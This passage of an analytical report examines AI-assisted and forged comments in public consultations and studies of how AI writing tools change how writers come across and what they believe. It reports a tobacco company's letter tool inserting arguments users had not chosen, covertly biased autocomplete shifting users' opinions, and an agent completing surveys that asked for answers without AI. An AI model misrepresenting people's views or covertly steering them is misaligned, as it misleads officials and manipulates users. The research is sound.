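In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have phased down sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, traced the opposing comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, and he did not answer questions about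 who had paid for the campaign.

The district's staff grew suspicious, partly because one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. They contacted 172 people named on the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reached four more people, who all said they had sent nothing.

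These numbers are enough to warrant an investigation but not to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were forged. Even if the five people who answered the district were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of forgeries would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone who discovers a forged letter in their name has a strong reason to reply, while someone who did send one may see no need to. Others may have clicked a button in an advertisement and forgotten about it. To estimate the share to within 10 percentage points, the district would need roughly 100 replies, which at the same response rate means contacting about 3,400 people, and the bias in who replies would remain.

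CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent or used AI to fabricate messages. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company did not use AI tools in this campaign, though it offers clients an AI feature for personalizing messages. He says it contacted more than half a million people in the region to produce the 20,000 messages. That is a yield of about 4%, so the total alone doesn't suggest forgery. But the district received several messages that came from one CiviClick address and had been made to look as if different people sent them. No authority had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote, in about March 2026.

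It is also unclear how much the letters mattered. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the letters almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink has publicly taken credit for the result. But almost 40 local governments opposed the rules too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.

The evidence of forgery is a little firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a coalition organized by a business group used another platform, Speak4, to email the board of the regional air district. According to the Sierra Club's press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least 10 of these emails were sent in people's names without their consent. (An "astroturf" campaign imitates grassroots support.) The release accompanied a letter in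 which 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to look into both campaigns. The release's subheading refers to a flood of "AI-generated comments", which goes beyond the evidence, though most of the text is more cautious about the role of AI. Speak4 advertises AI features, as CiviClick does, but an email sent in someone's name without their consent is a forgery whether or not AI wrote it.

### A tobacco company's letter writer

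There is much better evidence that AI wrote letters for a campaign in the European Commission's 2026 consultation on its tobacco laws. The Commission received 88,000 responses in a month, where similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Dutch public broadcasters analyzed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 22,500, or 35%. According to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), in which the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking summarizes the investigation, most of those came from a tool set up by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers directed people to the tool, with the company's name in small print. Users said whether they smoked, which products they used and which of eleven considerations mattered to them. The tool then wrote a letter in the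 first person, ready to submit.

On this account, the users were real people who knew they were sending a comment and chose to send it, so their letters meet the minimum condition. But their consent covered less than it seemed to. Ten of the eleven considerations were arguments against stricter rules, and in at least 50 letters the tool added arguments that the user had not selected. Fifty is a tiny fraction of 22,500, but it is only the number the journalists could establish. The Commission could reasonably take the letters as a sign that thousands of smokers were willing to object when the company made it easy. It would be a mistake to treat the arguments in them as a sample of what smokers think, because Philip Morris had chosen nearly all of the considerations users could select.

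### What AI-text detectors can show

Ordinary regulatory filings seem to contain far less AI text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* covers all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, one on the move to internet-based phone networks and one on satellite licensing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classed 131 of them (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The commenters were mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, many of which have lawyers to write for them, and nobody was trying to simulate a popular movement. The institute acknowledges that a flood is likelier in proceedings that attract mass comments. The tobacco consultation did attract them, and the AI share there was 35%.

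Pangram divides a document into overlapping passages and scores each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In a filing by the telecommunications company Embratel, the first seven of 17 passages scored 0.04 or less, while later ones on more technical requirements mostly scored above 0.5. The institute infers that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the routine parts. That may be right, but a detector that tended to mistake formulaic legal prose for AI writing could produce a similar pattern.

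Such mistakes matter most when officials use a score to reject individual comments. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the human ones. It will flag 95 AI comments and 99 human ones, so if an agency rejects every flagged comment, more than half of those it rejects will be human-written. Errors do less damage when researchers only estimate the total amount of AI text, because they can correct for a known error rate. Liang, Zhang and colleagues' figure for consumer complaints is an estimate of this kind.

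Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not test the minimum condition. It would find nothing in the UK's bot responses, which contained no text, and it would pass a forged letter if a person had written the template. But it would flag a comment that a resident had drafted with a chatbot, read carefully and signed. The institute's own post opens with a statement that an AI model wrote all of it from an economist's prompts, and the institute published it under its own name. A detector would correctly label that post AI-generated, even though the institute clearly stands behind it.

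### When authorship matters in law

In US notice-and-comment rulemaking, agencies treat comments as information, not votes, and must answer the significant points they raise. Authorship is mostly irrelevant to that duty. If a comment identifies a real error in the agency's cost estimate, the agency has to deal with the error whether the comment came from a lawyer, a chatbot or an impostor, and it need only answer a thousand copies of the same point once.

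Whether a named person stands behind a comment matters when the comment's value depends on who sent it. A nurse's letter about her asthmatic patients is testimony, and is worth little if the nurse does not exist. Some bodies also give less weight to certain senders. The UK consultation required every respondent to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed them. The government summarized their views but disregarded them when it set policy, because of a treaty that protects health policy from the industry. Someone using a false name or a bot can avoid this by declaring no links.

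Authorship also matters when officials treat numbers as a measure of public support. The elected and appointed officials on the South Coast board can weigh opinion as they like, and 20,000 letters from constituents mean something different to them than 20,000 from a contractor's database. A federal agency that cites the number of comments to show public support for its rule is claiming authorization from the public, even though the law did not require it to. Forging a letter also wrongs the person whose name is on it, even if no official reads it.

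### Two bills

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the bill, H.R. 9643, in June 2026, and a committee had it on the agenda for a meeting on July 22. The requirement would help against automated responses like those in the UK. It would do little about forgery, because the person submitting a comment could be a campaign firm employee using a stranger's name.

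The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose "substance" comes primarily from software rather than a person. A resident who gives a chatbot three objections and asks for a letter has arguably supplied the substance, while one who types "write a comment against this rule" has not, but the agency receives the same kind of letter from both. The bill leaves open how to treat computer-generated comments. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would adopt its own policy within a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report within two years on how common these comments are and how to identify them.

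The bill would set clearer rules for mass comments, meaning large organized batches of identical or "substantively identical" letters. Agencies would label them and could publish one sample with a count instead of every copy. The bill calls mass comments a vital part of rulemaking and would not change how agencies consider them. Publishing a single sample would make dockets easier to read, but it could also hide forgeries, because people would have a harder time discovering that someone had used their name if the docket no longer listed every name.

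State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced California's SB 1159 on February 18, 2026. According to Planning Magazine, the bill specifies that "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open-meeting and public-records laws do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots, so that agencies could ignore AI-generated comments. This is consistent with Hobbes's view that inanimate things cannot be authors. But the definition helps only when an agency knows that a machine sent the comment, and a forged letter arrives under a human name. An agency could also dismiss residents who knew exactly what they were sending if it took "generated by AI" to cover any comment a chatbot had worded.

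Cabaldon also worries about honest comments. Writing to an agency used to take some effort, so officials could tell from the letters how much people cared. AI can bring that effort close to zero. If it does, a thousand authentic letters are weaker evidence of strong feeling than they once were, although each still comes from someone who agreed to send it.

Asking the people named on comments whether they agreed to them is the most direct test of the minimum condition, but neither bill would require agencies to do it. An agency could email each sender a link and count the comment only after the sender confirmed it. This would settle how to treat people who don't reply, which the South Coast inquiry did not do for the 167 people who never answered. A forger could still create an email address for each name, and some genuine commenters would miss the message. Azzurra Moores of the think tank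 Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. That seems a good reason not to require confirmation before reading an argument, since an agency can assess an argument without knowing who sent it. It is a weaker reason not to require confirmation when the agency wants to present the number of comments as public support.

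## Whether AI-written text says what the person thinks

Suppose a resident confirms by email that she sent the council a letter about a bus route. The council now knows that a real person agreed to send it, but not whether it describes her view. A chatbot may have written it from a one-line request, and she may have approved it at a glance, as some users of Philip Morris's letter writer apparently did. The more closely people compare a draft with what they think, the stronger the evidence their approval gives that the text states their view.

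### How AI drafts change readers' impressions

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each responded to three political proposals from a pool of 100 on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and climate policy. For each proposal, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a new paragraph. They asked the writer to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

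Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were light. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Most writers preferred the AI paragraph even when the model had received only their numerical rating and had to make up every reason. Some of those reasons probably matched the writers' own, since the arguments on familiar issues are limited. But the writers had just listed their reasons and could have noticed any difference.

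About ten readers, who didn't know that AI might be involved, rated each paragraph on 29 attributes of the text and its apparent author. The comparison kept the writers' edits and left out drafts that writers liked less than their own paragraphs. AI assistance changed the ratings on all 29 attributes. The table shows some of the attributes rated from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
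|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Writer feels disgust | −3.5 |
| Writer feels anger | −3.7 |

When writers used AI, readers also thought they came from a more privileged background. The odds that a reader placed the writer above any given level of education rose by a factor of 5.3, so a writer with a 50% chance of seeming to have a degree without AI would have about an 84% chance with it. The odds rose by a factor of 4.4 for higher income and 4.1 for being a native English speaker.

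Writers seemed more alike with AI assistance than in their own words on 22 of the 29 attributes, partly because AI changed weak writing more than strong writing. Those who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

The three models distorted impressions by nearly the same amount, an average of 8.6 to 8.8 points. The amount the writer supplied made more difference, with an average shift of 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from and 6.0 when it had a finished paragraph to improve. These models date from mid-2025, but newer ones still have a common style. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. All three moved the writing in the same direction on all 13 features measured, toward longer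 words, more commas and fewer uses of "I".

A clumsy writer can misrepresent their own view, so the writers' own paragraphs may be an unfair standard. To check for this, Röttger and colleagues asked writers the same questions about themselves, such as how confident they were. Readers' impressions matched the writers' answers less closely when AI had helped with the paragraph.

### Whether approval settles the matter

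One response to these results is that the text does say what the writers think, because they could change anything they liked and mostly chose the AI draft over their own words. If they thought about that choice, the draft passes Frankfurt's endorsement test. Few people would say that a speech misrepresents a minister because an aide drafted it. Many people also find writing hard, and a rule against AI drafts would favor those who don't.

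There is some evidence that AI helps weaker writers get results. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to a federal consumer finance regulator between 2015 and 2024. They estimate that using a language model raised the chance of favorable relief, such as a refund, by 6.9 percentage points. Consumers who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would understate the benefit.

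Courts seem harder to persuade than companies, because a judge has to test a claim against the law, while a company can grant a refund just because a letter is persuasive. *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers people who file civil cases in US federal courts without a lawyer. Complaints that showed signs of AI writing contained more citations than others, but judges dismissed them more often. AI may have made weak cases look better without making them stronger, or encouraged people to file cases they otherwise wouldn't have.

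A letter can win a refund without being accurate. The consumer loses nothing if the bank imagines someone with a degree, but a council that asks residents about a bus route wants to know what they think. Making a text more persuasive can conflict with making it accurate. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, but there was no measurable advantage where it had changed them little. This doesn't prove that AI persuades by misrepresenting people, because the measure of distortion included welcome changes such as greater clarity.

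The case against relying on approval is that people approve changes they say they don't want. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that various effects of AI on their writing would be okay. Making their writing clearer scored 80.8, but making their political views seem more extreme scored 35.0. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions or background came across. The AI drafts had all of these effects, and most writers still preferred them.

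In a second experiment with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the drafts or preferred them, which suggests that the problem wasn't simply a lack of awareness. However, the warnings were not specific to the paragraph on the screen, and rereading it may not help a writer much, since she already knows how strongly she feels. She would learn more from an estimate of how extreme strangers would think her. Röttger and colleagues could have provided one, because they had trained a model to predict readers' ratings to within about six points on average. The model is too imprecise to detect the typical shift but good enough to detect large ones.

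In an experiment with 769 writers, the researchers tried to correct the AI drafts. Ordinary drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then generated several drafts at a time and used two reward models, trained on readers' earlier ratings, to pick the draft whose apparent stance was predicted to be closest to that of the writer's own text. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI draft fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than ordinary AI drafts did, because readers tend to rate writers higher on these qualities when they seem more extreme. A company that trains its writing assistant on users' preferences therefore has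 little reason to make it more faithful to their views.

People may also approve a text because they think it is effective, not because they think it sounds like them. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who used AI to answer vaccine-skeptical posts rated their replies as more effective but less authentic than unaided writers rated theirs. Röttger and colleagues asked writers which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion, and a writer could reasonably choose the more convincing one.

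Approval seems to settle who is responsible for a text, and it largely settles whether the writer authorized it. Writers who kept their drafts after a warning were roughly in the position the historical test describes, since they had learned something unwelcome about how the text was produced and did not withdraw it. But approval doesn't make the text good evidence of what they think. Anyone who treats the writer's word as decisive should also accept what writers said about their own confidence, which the AI drafts conveyed less accurately to readers.

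It is uncertain how well these results carry over to real consultations. The writers were paid participants with nothing at stake, and a resident writing about her own street might edit more carefully. But the participants had all written their own version first. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter usually hasn't, so they have nothing to compare the draft with.

### What officials lose when anger and doubt disappear

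A fall of 3.7 points in apparent anger is too small to notice in a single letter, but it could matter across a whole consultation, because a count of letters for and against doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose a council has to close one of two libraries, and 300 residents write to defend each. The first group is furious because their children have nowhere else to go after school, while the second would mildly prefer to keep their library. If chatbots made all 600 letters courteous and hopeful, the council would see equal support for the two libraries and miss the difference in how strongly residents felt.

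Officials need to know when people are angry, even if they think the anger is unjustified, because it helps them judge whether people will accept the decision. Anger is still an imperfect guide to harm, because some people get angry about minor problems and others have learned to stay polite about serious ones. A calm letter may also get a fairer hearing than an angry one.

Losing the emotion can also make readers less willing to help. In an experiment reported in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read emotional social media posts either as first written or after AI systems had passed them along about a hundred times. Readers found the altered posts less genuine and felt less moved to offer support. One round of AI drafting presumably does much less damage.

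The loss of doubt may be more serious. A resident who writes "I'm not sure this would work for people on night shifts" gives the council reason to think a later bus might win her over. If a chatbot changes this to "The plan fails night-shift workers", the council will probably count her as an opponent. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that even a request to fix only the grammar could cause such changes. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". The edited version dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The student never saw this edit, so the example doesn't show whether writers would catch such a change.

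AI can also make writers sound more doubtful than they are. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily took a neutral position 69% more often than those without access. They said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

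A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position in some form. Participants in the happiness study could ask the chatbot an open question, and chatbots tend to answer those with arguments on both sides. So a draft may overstate or understate a person's conviction depending on how they prompt the AI.

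The two studies also measured emotion differently, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict. AI edits to the student essays increased both positive and negative words, while readers in the UK study perceived less anger. For example, a letter that calls a plan "deeply troubling" contains a negative word but sounds less angry than one that calls it a joke.

AI can change the social background a letter writer appears to have. This can help the resident, because an official who would have dismissed a badly spelled letter may take the AI version seriously. But if every letter seems to come from a well-educated native speaker, the council may conclude that it failed to reach anyone else. Councils can avoid some of these errors by asking people directly about their background and having them rate how strongly they feel and how sure they are. Respondents can exaggerate, but a chatbot's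 style won't alter ratings they choose themselves.

### Answers written wholly by a model

Some people paste a question into a chatbot and submit whatever comes back, without giving it any opinion to express. This is especially tempting in paid surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. It flagged respondents who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

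On Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, this method flagged 8% of those who took the basic survey. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged 83.7%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. Two simple questions helped to separate flagged respondents from the rest. When asked for the shape of a red ball, flagged respondents usually described a sphere, while the others mostly said it was round or a circle. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153.

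Xu and Malkin also tried to discourage AI use. On Prolific, they asked one group to promise to answer without AI, and the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, though such a small difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

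The content of the answers also differed. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 29.6% of the presumed human respondents wanted it deleted, against 11.1% of those flagged. The flagged answers typically covered four themes instead of one, but were more alike. If half the answers to a consultation came from a model, and these rates applied, support for deletion would appear to be about 20% instead of 30%, and an official would have no reason to suspect the error.

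However, those rates may reflect differences between the two platforms more than the use of AI. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. Only 67.4% of flagged respondents correctly answered a reading comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of the others, so many of the flagged respondents were probably answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, and carelessly. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI.

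AI agents that fill in forms by themselves are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin had three of them attempt the survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey included a request for answers written without AI, Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. In the surveys they completed, Claude and Perplexity's agent nearly always disclosed the use of AI when there was a question about it. A public body could easily add the same request and question to its own forms, although a determined user could tell an agent to lie.

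For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about AI use among online workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from such workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer this survey. About 12% of those who gave an opinion said that AI use was never acceptable, while 18% would allow it for polishing language. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend restricting AI when a study is about attitudes or personal experience and allowing some help when it asks for facts.

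Polishing may affect a study's results even though the respondent has already supplied the answer. Xu and Malkin assume it would not, but in the UK experiments, readers' impressions shifted even when the model only improved a finished paragraph. Polishing is still much better than having a model invent the answer, but researchers who want to know how confident or angry people are should ask for their unpolished words.

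### When the input sought is lived experience

British health researchers often ask patients to help plan studies, because people who live with an illness may know things about it that clinicians don't. In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI could push these patients aside. Their main example is Panelyze, a system based on Claude that creates fictional patients and has them discuss a research project. Its developers present it as preparation for work with real patients and hope it can represent groups that patient panels usually lack. The news site HTN (2025) reports that professional coordinators at NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, rated feedback from simulated panels as comparable to feedback from human panels.

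Lammons and colleagues call it a category error to treat a model's output as lived experience. A model can imitate how patients write, but it has not had the illness. Its feedback could still be useful, since much of what patients say is already on record and a model may repeat it accurately. But researchers consult patients partly to hear what they did not expect, such as which words upset parents in a neonatal intensive care unit. Coordinators who judge feedback by its relevance can't easily tell what is missing. The feedback is also likely to be least reliable for the groups that researchers most want to add, because the model's training data may underrepresent or stereotype them.

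Another argument is that patient involvement changes the people who take part. Researchers learn that they have misunderstood a disability, and patients gain confidence and some influence over research that affects them. A simulated panel gives patients no influence and, like the town council's forecast, cannot authorize anything.

The article is an opinion piece by three professionals who organize patient involvement and one member of the public, so most of its authors have a stake in the work they defend. They welcome some uses of AI, including translation, captions and help for neurodivergent contributors in preparing what they will say. Their checklist advises researchers to consult at least one person with relevant experience whenever someone could answer from experience. That seems a low standard, since they also criticize researchers for treating one patient as representative of many.

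AI can also weaken the account of a real patient. In the personal stories that van Nuenen tested, AI rewriting made descriptions of what the narrator did and saw less common, and phrases such as "looking back" more common. "I pressed the buzzer and nobody came for an hour" is much more useful to a hospital, which can investigate it, than "Looking back, I felt unsupported." Asking the models to preserve the author's voice almost entirely prevented the loss of descriptions of action, so patients who want help with their writing should probably include that request. Even then, words such as "because" became less common, and some of the narrator's own explanation of events was lost.

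Telling readers that AI helped write a text can make them less willing to accept it as the voice of real people. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories that AI had composed from real residents' responses and that included quotations from them. After learning how the stories were made, one reader still found them helpful for showing different opinions but "would not take them as actual voices."

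## How writing with AI changes the writer's own view

If a letter written with AI overstates a resident's opposition to a bus route, the council can still learn her actual opinion by asking her. But if writing with AI changed her opinion, she will sincerely confirm what the letter says, and the council will record a view she might not hold if she had written alone.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds used an autocomplete assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a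 standard deviation in either direction, enough to move an average person to roughly the 58th percentile of the unassisted group. The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not measure how any one person's view changed.

### Two experiments on biased autocomplete

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two larger experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered their plans for both before collecting data. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers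 had instructed to favor testing, and could press tab to accept them. Others read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide its purpose.

The writers with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the unaided writers, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). That average could come from half of them moving one step, or from one in eight going all the way from no to yes. A public body that counts votes would care which of these happened, because someone who moves from 4 to 5 was already going to vote yes.

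Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with autocomplete. If autocomplete worked only by exposing people to arguments they hadn't considered, the list should have worked about as well. But the comparison doesn't show why autocomplete had the stronger effect. Autocomplete users saw the arguments while writing their own, and possibly more than once. A list in which every item favors testing may also be easier to recognize as one-sided.

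About 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, so comparing it with the unaided writers probably understates the effect. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept less from an assistant they disagree with, so those who accepted nothing had probably started out further from the assistant's position than the unaided writers.

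In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Writers with the assistant moved from their earlier answers toward the views in its suggestions, while unaided writers showed no such shift.

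Few of them noticed the bias. About three-quarters said the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The three-quarters figure probably overstates how many people missed the bias, since a writer could agree with that phrase because the suggestions were reasonable, without thinking about balance. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of writers who disagreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

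### Reactive writing

Any explanation of these results must account for people who refused every suggestion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people from the US and UK right after they wrote about social media with a one-sided assistant based on GPT-3. The interviewers replayed each session and paused at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking.

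People normally begin writing by searching their memory for experiences and arguments to put into words. Inline suggestions interrupt this search because they appear a second or two after the writer stops typing, just when the writer is working out what to say next, and they are hard not to read. One interviewee said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

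The writer then judges the suggestion. Deciding whether they agree with it takes less effort than working out what they think, and interviewees agreed easily. They accepted sentences they would not have written themselves because these were well phrased or didn't contradict anything they had planned to say. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full and then began accepting them without reading to the end.

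After accepting a suggestion, the writer adapts it. One interviewee took the assistant's general sentence about social media connecting people and supported it by explaining, from personal experience, how it does so. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this step may help explain why opinions change, since people tend to find arguments more persuasive when they elaborate on them themselves. Interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested. Three of the 19 found the assistant constantly intrusive, and one of them typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

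Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, including 462 without AI. The logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its result but do not replicate it. On average, writers took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading and judging suggestions apparently took much of the time they saved on typing.

When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the essay covered that topic were 3.97 times as high. When the researchers excluded the words writers had accepted from the assistant, the odds that the remaining text covered it were still 1.65 times as high. A topic with a 20% chance of appearing without a suggestion would have about a 50% chance at the higher ratio and 29% at the lower one. Suggestions therefore predicted what people typed themselves, but the lower ratio includes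 people who accepted other suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues provide the evidence about people who accepted no suggestions.

The association may partly reflect the writer's effect on the suggestions. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will probably get a suggestion about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction and bullying than unaided writers did. But writers can raise a topic without taking the assistant's side on it. Two interviewees argued against suggestions they disliked, and their rebuttals would also register as influence in a count of topics.

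Reactive writing therefore explains what people write about better than why their opinions change. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, because inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own essay, as a stranger would. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. Easier recall is the most natural explanation for people who accepted no suggestions, although the suggestions could also have influenced what they typed themselves. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

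### Why warnings failed here and helped elsewhere

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who got no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people specifically that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News instead compares the warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it was that general, its failure is unsurprising. With 1,097 people divided among several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warnings.

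Warnings worked better in a medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the majority color determined the correct diagnosis. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI recommended an answer. It was right on 50 of them but always wrong on one type, in which only 60% of the cells were the majority color. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

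The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong. In the second and third experiments, the warning said that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
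| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never given AI help | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings, which roughly halved the errors. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and the gap between warned and unwarned participants afterwards could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI help. That is weak evidence without a clear difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

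Even so, there is good reason to expect warnings to work better for diagnoses than for opinions. Participants in the medical task could check the AI by looking at the picture again, while someone writing about fracking has nothing comparable to check against. Vicente and Matute's results offer some support for this. After switching off the AI, they included some pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Neither diagnosis was correct for these pictures, which makes them the closest the medical task comes to a question of opinion. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than those who had not to classify these pictures the way the AI had classified similar ones. In the first two experiments, where everyone had used the AI, warnings had no clear effect on how people classified them.

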